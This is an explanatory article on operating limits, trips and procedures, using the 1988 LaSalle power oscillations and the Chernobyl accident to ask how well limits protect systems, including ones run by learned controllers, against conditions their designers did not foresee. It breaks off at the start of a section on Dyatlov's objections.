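# Can operating procedures keep learned controllers out of unsafe conditions their designers did not foresee?

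## What are operating limits, and what is a learned controller?

An operating limit is a stated bound on something measurable, such as pressure, speed or temperature, that people must stay within when they run a machine. Airliners have maximum speeds, chemical reactors have maximum temperatures, and every American nuclear power station has a book of limits that forms part of its licence. Operating procedures accompany the limits and are written instructions for what to do, and in what order, when the machine is in a recognised condition. Engineers developed both for machines controlled by people or fixed formulas. Some machines are now run by learned controllers, which are trained models whose behaviour comes from data or simulation rather than from rules a designer wrote, and the older kind of limit has to work with these controllers too.

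### A squealing microphone

A public-address system can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A microphone picks up a voice, an amplifier strengthens it, and a loudspeaker plays it into the hall, where some of the sound returns to the microphone. The *plant* is the physical system under control, here the microphone, amplifier, loudspeaker and hall together. The *controller* is whatever reads measurements of the plant and sets its inputs, here a technician who listens and moves a volume slider.

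Suppose each trip round the loop multiplies the returning sound by a factor g, so that after n trips a stray noise has gⁿ times its original strength. If g is 0.9, twenty trips shrink the noise to about 12% of its original strength, and nobody notices it. If g is 1.1, twenty trips make it nearly seven times stronger, and a hundred would make it almost 14,000 times stronger if the amplifier did not run out of power first. Sound crosses three and a half metres in about a hundredth of a second, so at that distance a hundred trips take about one second. The audience hears a squeal caused by *destabilising feedback*, a loop in which a disturbance causes effects that enlarge it.

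The system behaves quite differently when g is above 1 than when it is below 1. Each of these ranges is a *regime*, a region of operating conditions in which the plant behaves in one characteristic way. The slider doesn't mark the border between them. A technician can nudge the volume up nine times without trouble, then set off the squeal with a tenth nudge no bigger than the others.

The usual remedy is to find the squealing point at rehearsal, lower the slider a little, and put tape on the desk to mark its operating limit, the furthest it may go.

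### Rules and equipment

The tape works only if the technician sees and obeys it. Equipment can enforce some limits itself. An *interlock* blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, the amplifier might not switch on unless the slider is at zero. An *automatic trip* shuts the plant down when a measurement crosses a set value, without waiting for the controller to act. In the same way, a circuit could cut off the loudspeaker whenever the sound passed a certain level.

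A written rule can fail because someone is tired, hurried or under orders, while a trip can fail because its sensor is broken, its setting is wrong, or someone has switched it off. People tend to call both "the limits", but the difference matters a good deal in accidents. At Chernobyl in 1986, a written rule set the minimum number of control rods in the core, but no trip enforced it.

### The limits in an American reactor licence

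Nuclear regulation in the United States separates these things. Every reactor licence must include *technical specifications*. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013) explains for lay readers that these are in Appendix A of the licence. The rule 10 CFR 50.36 governs them, and the eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* gives its text as of July 2026. Three of the rule's categories matter most here.

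*Safety limits* are bounds on important process variables, such as pressure, that protect the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and get its permission before restarting.

*Limiting safety system settings* are the values at which automatic protective devices act. Where a variable has a safety limit, the setting must let the device correct the problem before the plant reaches that limit. For example, a plant may have a pressure limit of 1,325 pounds per square inch. Suppose that in the worst accident analysed, the pressure climbs by 20 pounds a second, the protective device takes three seconds to stop the rise, and the gauge may read 15 pounds too low (these three figures are invented). The pressure could then rise by 60 pounds after the device acts,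 and could already be 15 pounds above the reading, so the device must act at a reading of 1,250 or less.

*Limiting conditions for operation* set the lowest level of equipment performance at which the reactor may run. If one of a station's two emergency pumps is found to be faulty, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow, even if the reactor itself is running normally. Limiting conditions also include the starting assumptions of the accident studies. If a study assumed that the cooling water would be below a certain temperature when an accident began, the water must stay below that temperature during normal operation, or the study no longer applies.

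The safety system settings govern equipment, while the other two categories mostly require people to act. The rule lists procedures later, under "administrative controls", along with management, record-keeping and audits.

All the specifications must come from the analyses in the plant's safety analysis report, in which the applicant works through the accidents the plant has to withstand. An NRC manual explains that if the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds, the specification will impose a limit of 1,325 pounds. The invented trip setting above also depends on its analysis. If the pressure climbed by 50 pounds a second, faster than anyone considered, a trip at a reading of 1,250 would let it reach 1,415, even though the equipment worked as designed.

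So a change in what the analysis covers can shift the limits even if the rule about limits stays the same. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a large rewrite of its reactor regulations. The proposal would redefine which events a safety assessment must cover, to focus on "credible, realistic risks", though the summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not mention 50.36. According to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency hoped to send its commissioners a final version around the end of the year.

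### Why procedures come last

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard. Their next choice is passive protection, which works through physics or fixed structure and needs no power or signal, followed by active protection, which has to detect a problem and respond to it. Procedures are their last choice. In the hall, the technician could remove the loop by giving the listeners headphones instead of using the loudspeaker. A microphone that doesn't pick up sound from the loudspeaker's direction is passive protection, a circuit that detects a squeal and cuts the volume is active protection, and a notice asking speakers not to walk around with the microphone is a procedure.

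One machine often has several of these protections. Radiant, an American company developing a very small reactor, reports that its cooling system can carry away heat without power, which is passive protection. It also reports that a separate safety system triggers a shutdown within 300 milliseconds of detecting an emergency, which is active protection. This is the company's own account of a cooling demonstration, so it is more useful as an illustration of the two layers than as evidence that they work.

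Procedures rank last because a person has to notice the condition, recognise it, find the right instruction and carry out every step, perhaps in a hurry. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) contains the best-known estimates of how often this goes wrong. It sets out a method called THERP, and an NRC course includes THERP tables as an appendix. Swain and Guttmann estimated the chance of skipping any one item at about 1 in 1,000 when the list is short and the operator ticks off each step. For a list of more than ten items, the chance is about 3 in 1,000 if the operator ticks off each step and 1 in 100 if not. If the operator doesn't use the written instructions available, it is 5 in 100.

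These chances add up over a long procedure. If operators don't tick off steps and errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one of thirty steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Ticking off each step lowers it to about 9%. Neither figure accounts for colleagues catching mistakes, and the handbook's numbers rest heavily on expert judgement, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the problem. They also cover only the skipping of written steps in a procedure that fits the situation.

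That last condition is also the argument for keeping people involved. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), which covers nuclear control rooms, expects that some design assumptions will always turn out false, and concludes that operators must stay in the loop to deal with the results. Bye also doubts whether people who have only watched a machine for years will still be able to step in. People are still needed even though they come last in the order of preference, but that ranking is a reason not to rely on them for something that equipment could do.

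### What makes a controller a learned one

Most industrial controllers are formulas. The most common is the PID controller, which calculates its output from the error e, the difference between a measurement and its target value. The output is Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt. The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the constants Kp, Ki and Kd and can say what each of them does.

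A *learned controller* gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. In *reinforcement learning*, a common method, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. The result may be a neural network with many thousands of these numbers. Like the formula, it turns measurements into a valve position, but an engineer can't look up what each number means.

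Bye describes a machine-learning controller in the chemical industry that managed the level of liquid in a tank where a PID controller could not be used. It "worked perfectly" once trained, though Bye gives no test figures. According to Bye, such a controller would be acceptable in a nuclear plant if it had few enough inputs and outputs for engineers to test it for its intended use, and if a separate safety loop could shut the plant down when it failed. Bye does not think the safety loop itself is ready for AI-based methods.

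Testing also depends on whether the controller is still changing. Engineers can freeze a network after training so that the same readings always produce the same command. Bye accepts that machine-learning programs of this sort can, to a degree, be treated as ordinary deterministic software. If a controller keeps learning in service, however, the version running a month later is not the version that passed the tests. EE Power's *machine learning could enable automated microreactor control* describes a reinforcement-learning system for small reactors whose developers hope eventually for a self-learning loop that adapts as it runs. The system has so far worked only in simulation. A frozen controller, for its part, cannot adapt as pumps wear and fuel ages.

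### Where learned controllers run in late 2026

Learned controllers drive taxis on city streets and move some commercial robots, but they do not run American power reactors. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that formulas and model-based methods still dominated practical control.

Those reactors do use a lot of AI, but for paperwork. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting an October article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. The best-known tool, NIVA, became available to the whole fleet in August. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as helping staff navigate huge collections of documents. NIVA and its main rival are language models that provide information to people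 and are not used in plant operations. Bye's comparison suggests that the reason is reliability. A language model that answers correctly 94% of the time may be good enough for some work, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

A recent test on PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, is harder to classify. The reactor produces only enough power for about ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*. It was also the first in the country licensed for fully digital instruments and controls (*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, 2026), which makes it a convenient place to try out new software. In September, Patel (2026) wrote in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers had adjusted the reactor's power remotely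 and automatically. That description does not establish whether the controller was learned, because a device can be automatic without learning anything, as a simple thermostat is.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), dated 13 July, is the fullest account of such a test. The team first adjusted the power through what the laboratory calls a digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Commands from Idaho moved only one auxiliary control rod, to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and the reactor's own safety systems could override them. Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports how much of the rod's movement came from the learned model, whether the model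 did better than the control loop alone, or whether it was frozen.

In a separate Purdue project, the learned part predicts what actions would do but doesn't choose among them. Slides from March by Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describe a design in which written rules first narrow down the permitted actions. A neural network then forecasts the effect of each remaining action. A written scoring system discards any action forecast to break a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. The forecast still has to be right for the constraint to rule out a bad action.

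The tape on the mixing desk also depends on a forecast, because the technician placed it while the microphone was on its stand. If a speaker later picks up the microphone and walks towards the loudspeaker, g passes 1 and the hall fills with noise, even though the slider has not moved and is still within the limit. People set limits using what they know about a plant, which raises the question of how much protection those limits give against what they do not know.

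## How do operating limits protect a system with known destabilising feedback?

Boiling water reactors show how well limits work when engineers already know about the feedback. In these reactors, the cooling water boils inside the core. At high power and low water flow, the power can start to swing up and down every two or three seconds, each swing larger than the last. General Electric (GE), which designed the American reactors of this type, had studied the problem since its first power stations, and in 1984 it sent owners a list of precautions. The owner of the LaSalle station in Illinois left them out of its procedures because a calculation showed that the reactor was stable, but in March 1988 the reactor's power began to swing.

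### Why the power swings

Steam normally steadies this kind of reactor. Lochbaum (2017), in *Grand Gulf*, explains that neutrons split atoms much more readily after collisions with water molecules have slowed them down. Steam bubbles leave less water in the core, so the power falls. If the power rises, more water boils and the extra steam pushes the power back down. (In the Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, extra steam pushed the power up.)

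This restraint can disappear if it comes too late, according to *Boiling Water Reactor Core Power Stability* (1989), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC. The delay occurs because steam takes time to rise. *Power Oscillations*, a chapter of an NRC training manual, describes the process as a density wave.

When the flow of water into the bottom of a fuel channel dips for a moment, the same heat goes into less water, so a patch with more steam forms and starts to rise. A mixture of steam and water meets more resistance than water alone. The resistance is greatest near the top of the channel, where there is already the most steam, so much of the effect of the dip is delayed until the patch gets there. If the delay is about half a cycle, the channel resists the flow least when the flow is highest, so each swing in the flow makes the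 next one larger.

The nuclear reaction oscillates too. The NRC's *AEOD Concerns Regarding the Power Oscillation Event at LaSalle 2* (1988) describes the feedback loop. Extra steam lowers the power, and the lower power makes less steam. With less steam, resistance to flow drops, so more cool water enters the bottom of the core and the power rises until new steam lowers it again. At LaSalle, each cycle took about 2.5 seconds.

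High power makes the feedback loop less stable because it produces more steam, and low flow does the same because the steam takes longer to rise. Pumps normally force water through the core. When they stop, water still circulates, but much more slowly, because the heated mixture rises. Engineers plot power against flow on a map, where the dangerous corner has high power and low flow. Colder incoming water also usually makes the reactor less stable, as does a core that produces most of its power near the bottom.

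### The decay ratio

Engineers measure stability with the *decay ratio*, the size of one swing divided by the size of the swing before it, both measured from the average. It works like the factor g for the squealing microphone, with each swing counting as one trip round the loop.

With a ratio of 0.6, a disturbance of 2% of full power shrinks to 1.2% after one swing and to about 0.16% after five. With a ratio of 1.1, it grows to 100% in about 41 swings, or 103 seconds if each swing takes 2.5 seconds. At 1.05 the same growth would take about 200 seconds, and at 0.95 the disturbance would die away. The formula breaks down for large swings because other effects eventually stop the growth, but according to the NRC manual, the swings may reach many times full power before that happens.

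Designers kept the ratio below 0.5 in early boiling water reactors. Later cores packed more power into the same space and used different fuel, and their ratios rose towards 1. The NRC's *Lasalle Unit 2 Loss of Recirculation Pumps with Power Oscillation Event* (1988) describes the rule the agency adopted in 1986. The NRC accepted a ratio below 0.8, calculated by GE's method, as evidence that the core was stable. Otherwise, the owner had to adopt special operating limits. The NRC put the uncertainty of GE's method at 20%, so 0.8 seemed to leave just enough margin below 1.

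By then the agency regarded the matter as closed. The NRC's *Item B-19 Thermal-Hydraulic Stability* lists it as "RESOLVED", with no new requirements.

### LaSalle, 9 March 1988

The calculated decay ratio for LaSalle's Unit 2 was 0.60, so its owner, Commonwealth Edison, did not have to adopt GE's precautions. GE advised operators to insert control rods immediately if a pump stopped and left the reactor in the dangerous corner of the map, and to restart pumps only after doing so. Commonwealth Edison chose not to adopt these precautions, although the NRC had noted in its 1986 letter that many owners of similar reactors already had. The company also declined the NRC staff's suggestion to extend LaSalle's stability checks, which covered running on one pump, to running on two. The staff had suggested this because later loads of fuel were certain to have higher decay ratios.

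The NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Report* (1988) reconstructs the event from alarm printouts, recordings and interviews. At about 5:32 p.m., the reactor was running steadily at 84% of full power. A technician testing a water-level gauge opened the wrong valves, then closed them to correct the mistake. The resulting pressure pulse made other gauges read falsely low. The low readings triggered equipment meant for emergencies in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should, and this equipment switched off both of the pumps that drive water through the core.

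Power fell to about 40% within half a minute, but the control rods did not move. A safety device had moved the reactor into the region of the operating map that GE had warned about.

The sudden drop in power then disrupted the heaters that warm the incoming water, and they began shutting themselves off. In four minutes the water cooled by 45°F (25°C), which raised the power slightly and made the core less stable. Commonwealth Edison at first treated the loss of heating as a second abnormal condition that had to coincide with the first. The inspectors disagreed because the heaters could be expected to cut out every time both pumps stopped at high power.

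Between four and five minutes after the pumps stopped, the operators saw the power swinging between 25% and 50%. The pens on the control-room recorders were too slow to show the full swings. A high-speed recorder, whose data the operators could not see at the time, captured them. The inspectors read that data as showing swings from 20% to about 95%, although the NRC notice published later gives the peak as 75%.

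The operators had been trained to recognise what was happening but had much less guidance on how to stop it. The technical specifications required them to begin measures at once that would bring the reactor to hot shutdown within six hours. This was little help because the event lasted only seven minutes. The operators thought that inserting rods in the normal order would be too slow. A special group of more powerful rods was available, but the procedures mentioned it only for a loss of water heating. The operators wanted to avoid shutting the reactor down, and the procedure for lost pumps was mostly about restarting them, so they tried to restart them.

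The operators tried twice to restart the pump, but it would not start. The inspectors thought an interlock had blocked it, but nothing in the control room showed which one. The failure may have been lucky, because according to the NRC report on the feedback loop, a successful restart would have driven cold water into an unstable core and raised the power further.

The shift engineer then ordered a manual shutdown. Before anyone could carry it out, the power reached 118% and an automatic trip shut the reactor down.

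Another automatic trip did not act earlier, even though its setting fell with the pumped flow and was only 51% with both pumps off. It used a smoothed signal so that brief spikes would not shut the reactor down needlessly. A simple filter with a time constant of τ passes a fraction 1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²) of a swing with frequency f. Here τ was 6 seconds and f was about 0.45 cycles per second, so only about 6% of each swing got through. A peak 50 points above the average was reduced to 3 points above it. The inspectors found that the smoothed signal had never gone above about 45%.

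A similar lag protected the fuel. Fuel pellets take several seconds to pass on their heat, so the heat reaching the water changed little as the power swung. The inspectors estimated that the nuclear power in the hottest part of the core had peaked at about 312% of the full-power average, yet samples of the cooling water showed no sign of fuel damage.

### What the calculation had supported

GE repeated its stability analysis using data from the event, and the result depended heavily on how the analysts modelled the core and on inputs such as the distribution of power within it. Commonwealth Edison's review found that conditions when the swings began were only slightly worse than the original calculation had assumed. The NRC's *Power Oscillations in Boiling Water Reactors (BWRs)* (1988) concluded that such calculations were "not a reliable indicator" of whether a core would stay stable throughout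 a fuel cycle.

Past operation had also made the reactors seem more stable than they were. The NRC found 167 reported events since 1980 in which an American boiling water reactor lost one or both pumps while running. Apart from LaSalle, it found no American event with growing swings, though owners did not have to report small ones.

The operating limits at LaSalle therefore depended on the accuracy of the calculation behind them. Most of the gaps in the written protection, including the missing precautions and the limited training, came from one wrong number. The operators could not make up for all of these gaps in two minutes. The 118% trip worked even though nobody had predicted the swings, because it relied only on a measurement of the power.

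The 118% trip at LaSalle relied on power rising and falling together across the whole core. At Caorso, an Italian reactor, tests after two earlier shutdowns had shown that power could rise in one half of the core while it fell in the other. Detectors inside the core showed swings of 60%, but the average, which the trips used, moved by only 12%. If LaSalle had behaved like that, the trip would have acted much later.

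Shutting the reactor down also depends on the control rods going in. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considered large power swings combined with a failed shutdown the more serious threat. Taylor (1992), in *Regulatory Actions Resulting from the Staff's Review of the Power Oscillations Event*, reported that such swings might melt a small fraction of the fuel, although the containment would hold if operators followed their procedures and the backup systems worked. Researchers were still studying this case decades later. *Density-Wave Instability Characterization in Boiling Water Reactors under MELLLA+ Domain during ATWS* (2023) describes tests of swings that could repeatedly dry out and rewet the fuel's surface.

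### From a map to a detector

LaSalle restarted eight days after the event, under an order to shut the reactor down manually whenever both pumps stopped. In June the NRC asked every owner of a boiling water reactor to make sure it had suitable procedures and training, regardless of the reactor's calculated decay ratio.

A supplement in December 1988 marked three regions on the map of power and flow. Operators could not deliberately enter the two worst regions, and they could use the third only for certain rod movements during startup. If they saw swings of more than 10% in any of the three, they had to shut the reactor down. At LaSalle and other plants with a smoothed trip, they also had to shut down if both pumps stopped. Starting a pump was no longer an acceptable way to leave a restricted region.

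In 1992, Taylor, then the NRC's executive director for operations, called these rules "generally effective". But two reactors had already become unstable outside the regions that operators were supposed to avoid.

At Caorso in 1991, reactor power began to swing during a startup with cold incoming water and most of the power near the bottom of the core. The swings kept growing for a while even as the operator inserted control rods and the average power fell. In August 1992, operators at Washington Nuclear Plant 2 saw power swings of 25% and manually shut down the reactor. Taylor attributed these swings mainly to uneven power distribution, and partly to the fuel and its arrangement.

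The map plots only power and flow, so it shows neither of these causes. An operator could stay within the permitted area while something else moved the real border. In *Long-Term Solutions and Upgrade of Interim Operating Recommendations for Thermal-Hydraulic Instabilities* (1994), the NRC asked owners to strengthen their procedures again and to choose a permanent solution.

One solution, called Option I-A, enforces the map automatically. If the reactor enters the forbidden region, equipment either shuts it down or inserts selected rods, without waiting for an operator to decide. If the rods are not enough, a full shutdown follows a few seconds later. The region's boundary still comes from a calculation, so the NRC approved the method on condition that plants also had procedures to keep the distribution of power close to what the calculation assumed. According to the 2012 training manual,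 only two plants chose this option.

The operators of twenty-five reactors, including both at LaSalle, chose Option III, which detects the swings directly. The equipment combines signals from small groups of neighbouring detectors inside the core, so that a rise on one side does not cancel a fall on the other. Its main method measures the time between successive peaks, which is regular during an instability and irregular when the signal is only random noise. The equipment counts consecutive regular swings and shuts the reactor down when both the count and the size of the swings exceed their set limits in enough channels. The map still determines when the equipment is active, which is only when power is above 30% and flow is below 60%.

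Other plants needed less. Five used a written operating boundary, backed by an automatic shutdown that worked without the signal smoothing that had caused trouble at LaSalle. Two older reactors already averaged readings separately for each quarter of the core.

### How the detectors have performed

Option III does not need a correct prediction that the core will be stable, but it does need correctly calculated settings. In June 2001, GE told plant owners that the analysis behind those settings was not cautious enough, a problem that could affect every plant with Option III and some others. The NRC's *Part 21 Report* (2001) records that the operator of Nine Mile Point 2, in New York, declared the plant's detectors inoperable and went back to manual methods.

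Two years later, on 24 July 2003, the same reactor had a real instability. The detectors caught it and shut the reactor down in time. GE then found in the data that noise had kept resetting the count of regular swings, and it could not confirm that the detectors would act soon enough in every instability they were supposed to handle. Constellation Energy's *Oscillation Power Range Monitor Inoperable Due to Non-Conservative Settings For Adjustable Parameters* (2003) concludes that the detectors would have been inoperable, by the licence's definition, since their trip function was switched on in April 2000. Earlier testing had missed the fault because it set no specific requirement for how quickly the trip signal should come.

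The event at Perry, in Ohio, is the clearest case of a detector picking up power swings that operators could not see on their ordinary instruments. On 23 December 2004, both pumps dropped from fast to slow speed while the reactor was at full power. Power fell to 44%, then climbed to 55%. The detector sounded four alarms between 11:48 and 11:54 that night, then shut the reactor down nine minutes after the pumps had slowed. The fuel did not pass its safety limit.

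*Unplanned Automatic Oscillation Power Range Monitor SCRAM* (2005), a report by the operating company, FENOC, attributes the crew's delay in inserting rods to inadequate training and procedures. For technical reasons, the company had put off relying on the detector for more than three years. By the time it did, the paperwork for the change was already complete, so nothing prompted a review of what operators needed to know. In 1993 and 1994, crews at Perry had shut the reactor down by hand after similar pump faults, as their procedures then required. Adding the detector seems to have left the plant with weaker instructions. The fault returned two weeks after the automatic shutdown, by which time the company had given its crews extra training, and they shut the reactor down by hand within six minutes.

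At Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, the equipment was slower to protect the reactor than the written rule would have been. On 17 June 2016, faulty turbine valves began opening and closing, which raised and lowered the pressure in the reactor and made its power swing. Lochbaum gives the range as 63% to 76%, but in the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Task Force FAQ Log* (2017), inspectors describe periods with swings of more than 20%. The written rule, adopted after LaSalle, called for an immediate shutdown when swings reached 10%. The operators did not realise that the rule applied, and spent about 40 minutes trying to fix the valves.

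The swings at Grand Gulf came from the valves, and for most of that time the detector did not count them because they were too slow. When the operators inserted four rods to reduce power, the swings became smaller but faster. This brought them within the range the detector counts, and it shut the reactor down. The NRC explains that the detector ignores swings outside that range because they would not indicate the kind of instability its designers expected.

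## Why did the rules at Chernobyl fail to keep the reactor out of danger?

At LaSalle, shutting the reactor down ended the danger. Nearly two years earlier, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, Unit 4 exploded within about ten seconds of an operator pressing the emergency shutdown button, and the shutdown itself most likely set off the explosion. The crew had broken a rule that would have kept the reactor further from the condition in which a shutdown could do this. They did not know what the rule protected them from, and no instrument in front of them showed that they were breaking it.

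The fullest account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the group of expert advisers that wrote it. It revised the agency's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. It also reprints a 1991 report in which a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg checked the reactor's design and the crew's actions against the rules of the time.

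### How steam pushed the power up

In Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, so the chain reaction does not depend on the water. The water carries away heat, but it also absorbs neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer of them, which leaves more to split uranium atoms. Power then rises, which boils more water.

The *void coefficient* measures this effect as the change in reactivity when another 1% of the coolant's volume turns into steam bubbles, or "voids". Reactivity is (k − 1)/k, where each generation of fissions causes k times as many in the next. It is zero when the power is steady and positive when the power is rising.

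Engineers often compare reactivity with β, the fraction of neutrons that appear seconds after a fission instead of at once. In an RBMK, β is about half a per cent. While reactivity is below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough for a control system to respond in time. Above β, the reaction grows without them, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

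Calculations made after the accident gave a void coefficient of −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percent of steam in the coolant for an RBMK full of fresh fuel, and between +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for one that had settled into normal refuelling. In the reactor with older fuel, turning all the water into steam would raise reactivity by 0.02 to 0.025, which is four to five times the delayed neutron fraction, β.

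The coefficient changed sign because staff removed absorbers from the reactor as its fuel aged. Fresh fuel reacts so strongly that a new RBMK needed around 200 extra absorbers, fixed in some of its fuel channels. Removing them as the fuel weakened kept the reactor running and got more energy out of each load. The water then did a larger share of the absorbing, so losing it to steam raised reactivity more. At Chernobyl's Unit 1, the measured effect of steam went from −0.16β with 215 absorbers to +4.9β with 39, and Unit 4 had one absorber left on the night of the accident.

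Hotter fuel also acted as a feedback, tending to lower the power, and near full power this outweighed the effect of the steam. Below about 20% of full power, or 640 megawatts (MW) of heat, the steam effect was stronger, according to INSAG-1, so the reactor was least stable at low power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, explained in *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI) in 1991 that the same small rise in power produces many times more steam by volume at low power than at high power.

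### The fifteen-rod rule

One rule, about the *operating reactivity margin*, did restrain this feedback, although the people following it thought it had a different purpose. The margin is the reactivity the core would gain if operators pulled out every control rod, measured in standard rods. A partly inserted rod counts as a fraction, so 30 rods that each absorb half as much as a standard rod give a margin of 15.

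At full power, the procedures called for a margin of at least 26 to 30 rods. Below 26, the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

The core was 7 metres high and almost 12 metres wide, so large that distant parts behaved almost like separate reactors. Operators constantly moved rods in and out to keep the power evenly spread, and they thought the margin existed to leave them enough rods to do this. The procedures treated it the same way and left it off their list of important parameters to control. But the margin also held down the void coefficient, because inserted rods absorb neutrons just as the fixed absorbers did, and it kept some rods far enough into the core to shut the reactor down quickly.

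The crew had to rely on a computer about 50 metres from the control desk, which calculated the margin from some 4,000 inputs. The calculation took 10 to 15 minutes according to INSAG-7, although the Shteynberg commission also mentions a five-minute cycle. Either way, the result was out of date whenever conditions were changing. The reactor had no alarm or automatic shutdown for a low margin.

The number 15 had no firm basis either. A design document for a later stage of the plant allowed the chief engineer to approve operation below the normal minimum for up to three days, but never below 10. The Shteynberg commission took such contradictions as evidence that the designers had not treated the margin as a safety limit.

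### Shutdown rods that could add reactivity

Each main control rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a 4.5-metre length of graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the rod's channel when the absorber was withdrawn, but it was shorter than the core. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

When the rods started down, absorber entered at the top and reduced the reaction there. At the bottom, graphite displaced water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to displace the lower water column, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

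Whether a shutdown helped or hurt in those first seconds depended on how many rods were already partly in. Calculations cited by the Shteynberg commission show the pattern:

| Margin when the shutdown begins | Early effect of inserting the rods |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Reduction of less than β over the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

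The rule told operators to shut down when the margin got too low, but the lower it got, the worse the shutdown worked.

### The night of the accident

The crew had planned to use a routine shutdown to test whether a turbine, after losing its steam, would spin long enough to power the cooling pumps until emergency diesel generators took over. They began lowering the power early on 25 April, but the regional grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity, and the reactor stayed at about half power until 11:10 p.m.

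At 12:28 a.m., while the operator was switching between control systems, the power fell from about 500 MW to 30 MW. Investigators never established why. Xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons strongly, builds up for hours after a drop in power, so the crew had to withdraw more rods to bring the power back. By 1:03 they had steadied it at 200 MW, although the test plan called for at least 700. Engineers at another plant later calculated the margin at 8 rods, using data recorded at 1:22:30.

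The test started at 1:23:04. As the turbine slowed, the flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15%, but the automatic control kept the power steady. At 1:23:40 the operator pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signaled that the power was too high and rising too fast.

Xenon had collected mainly in the middle of the core, so the top and bottom were running almost independently. According to the Shteynberg commission, the graphite raised the power in the bottom half, the water there boiled, and the void feedback then drove the power up further. In one set of calculations, a change of only 20% in the assumed starting distribution determined whether total power reached 31 or 64 times its starting level after 6.5 seconds. Even the lower figure is 6,200 MW, nearly twice full power, and most of it was in one part of the core.

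INSAG was more cautious, considering the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but thinking nobody could be certain what had started the surge. The RBMK designers' institute calculated in 1990 that the rods alone would not have done enough damage, and suggested that something else, such as trouble with the pumps, must have contributed. The Shteynberg commission pointed out that four years of investigation had produced no quantitative proof of any such cause.

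### Which rules had the crew broken?

In August 1986, Soviet officials told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the accident was caused by an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the crew. INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, had little independent evidence and largely accepted this explanation in its report INSAG-1. Six years later, it reexamined the accusations.

| Accusation in 1986 | INSAG's later finding |
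|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 MW | No rule prohibited this |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule prohibited this, though the flow through some pumps was above its limit |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could approve this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked the trip that acts when both turbines stop | The procedures required this at low power |
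| They disabled the trip for low water in the steam drums | They had not, though they left it at the wrong setting |
| They let the margin fall below 15 rods | They had, and this was more serious than INSAG had realised |

Nothing in the reactor's design, the regulations or the instructions restricted running it below 700 MW. After certain faults on the electricity grid, the procedures even required operators to reduce power to 200 to 300 MW, and they set no limit on how long the reactor could stay there. INSAG-1 had said that the operating procedures restricted running below 700 MW, but INSAG had relied on what Soviet experts told it in conversation.

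The Shteynberg commission considered a reactor at full power with a margin of 26 rods, which the rules allowed. It found that if a grid fault made the power drop to 200 to 300 MW, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods about an hour later without any mistake by the crew. The rules then required the crew to shut the reactor down, which might have caused the same accident.

INSAG came to think that the blocked turbine trip might only have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds sooner, because it would have sent the same faulty rods into the same core when the test began. INSAG-1 had claimed that the trip would have saved the reactor.

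INSAG still thought that "critical actions of the operators were most ill judged". When the crew could not reach the planned power, they changed the test instead of stopping to work out what state the reactor was in. They had also withdrawn nearly all the rods so far that even well-designed rods would have been slow to act. David Mosey, in a summary for NEI, accepts much of this description but considers the emphasis unfair, because the crew worked in an industry that put electricity production first. He also notes that a new shift had taken over at midnight, so the people running the test were not the ones originally assigned to it.

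### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov (1995) made the most detailed attack on INSAG-7 in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for NEI. He had drawn up the test programme, was in the control room that night, and spent almost four years in prison for the accident, so he had inside knowledge and a strong reason to blame the designers.

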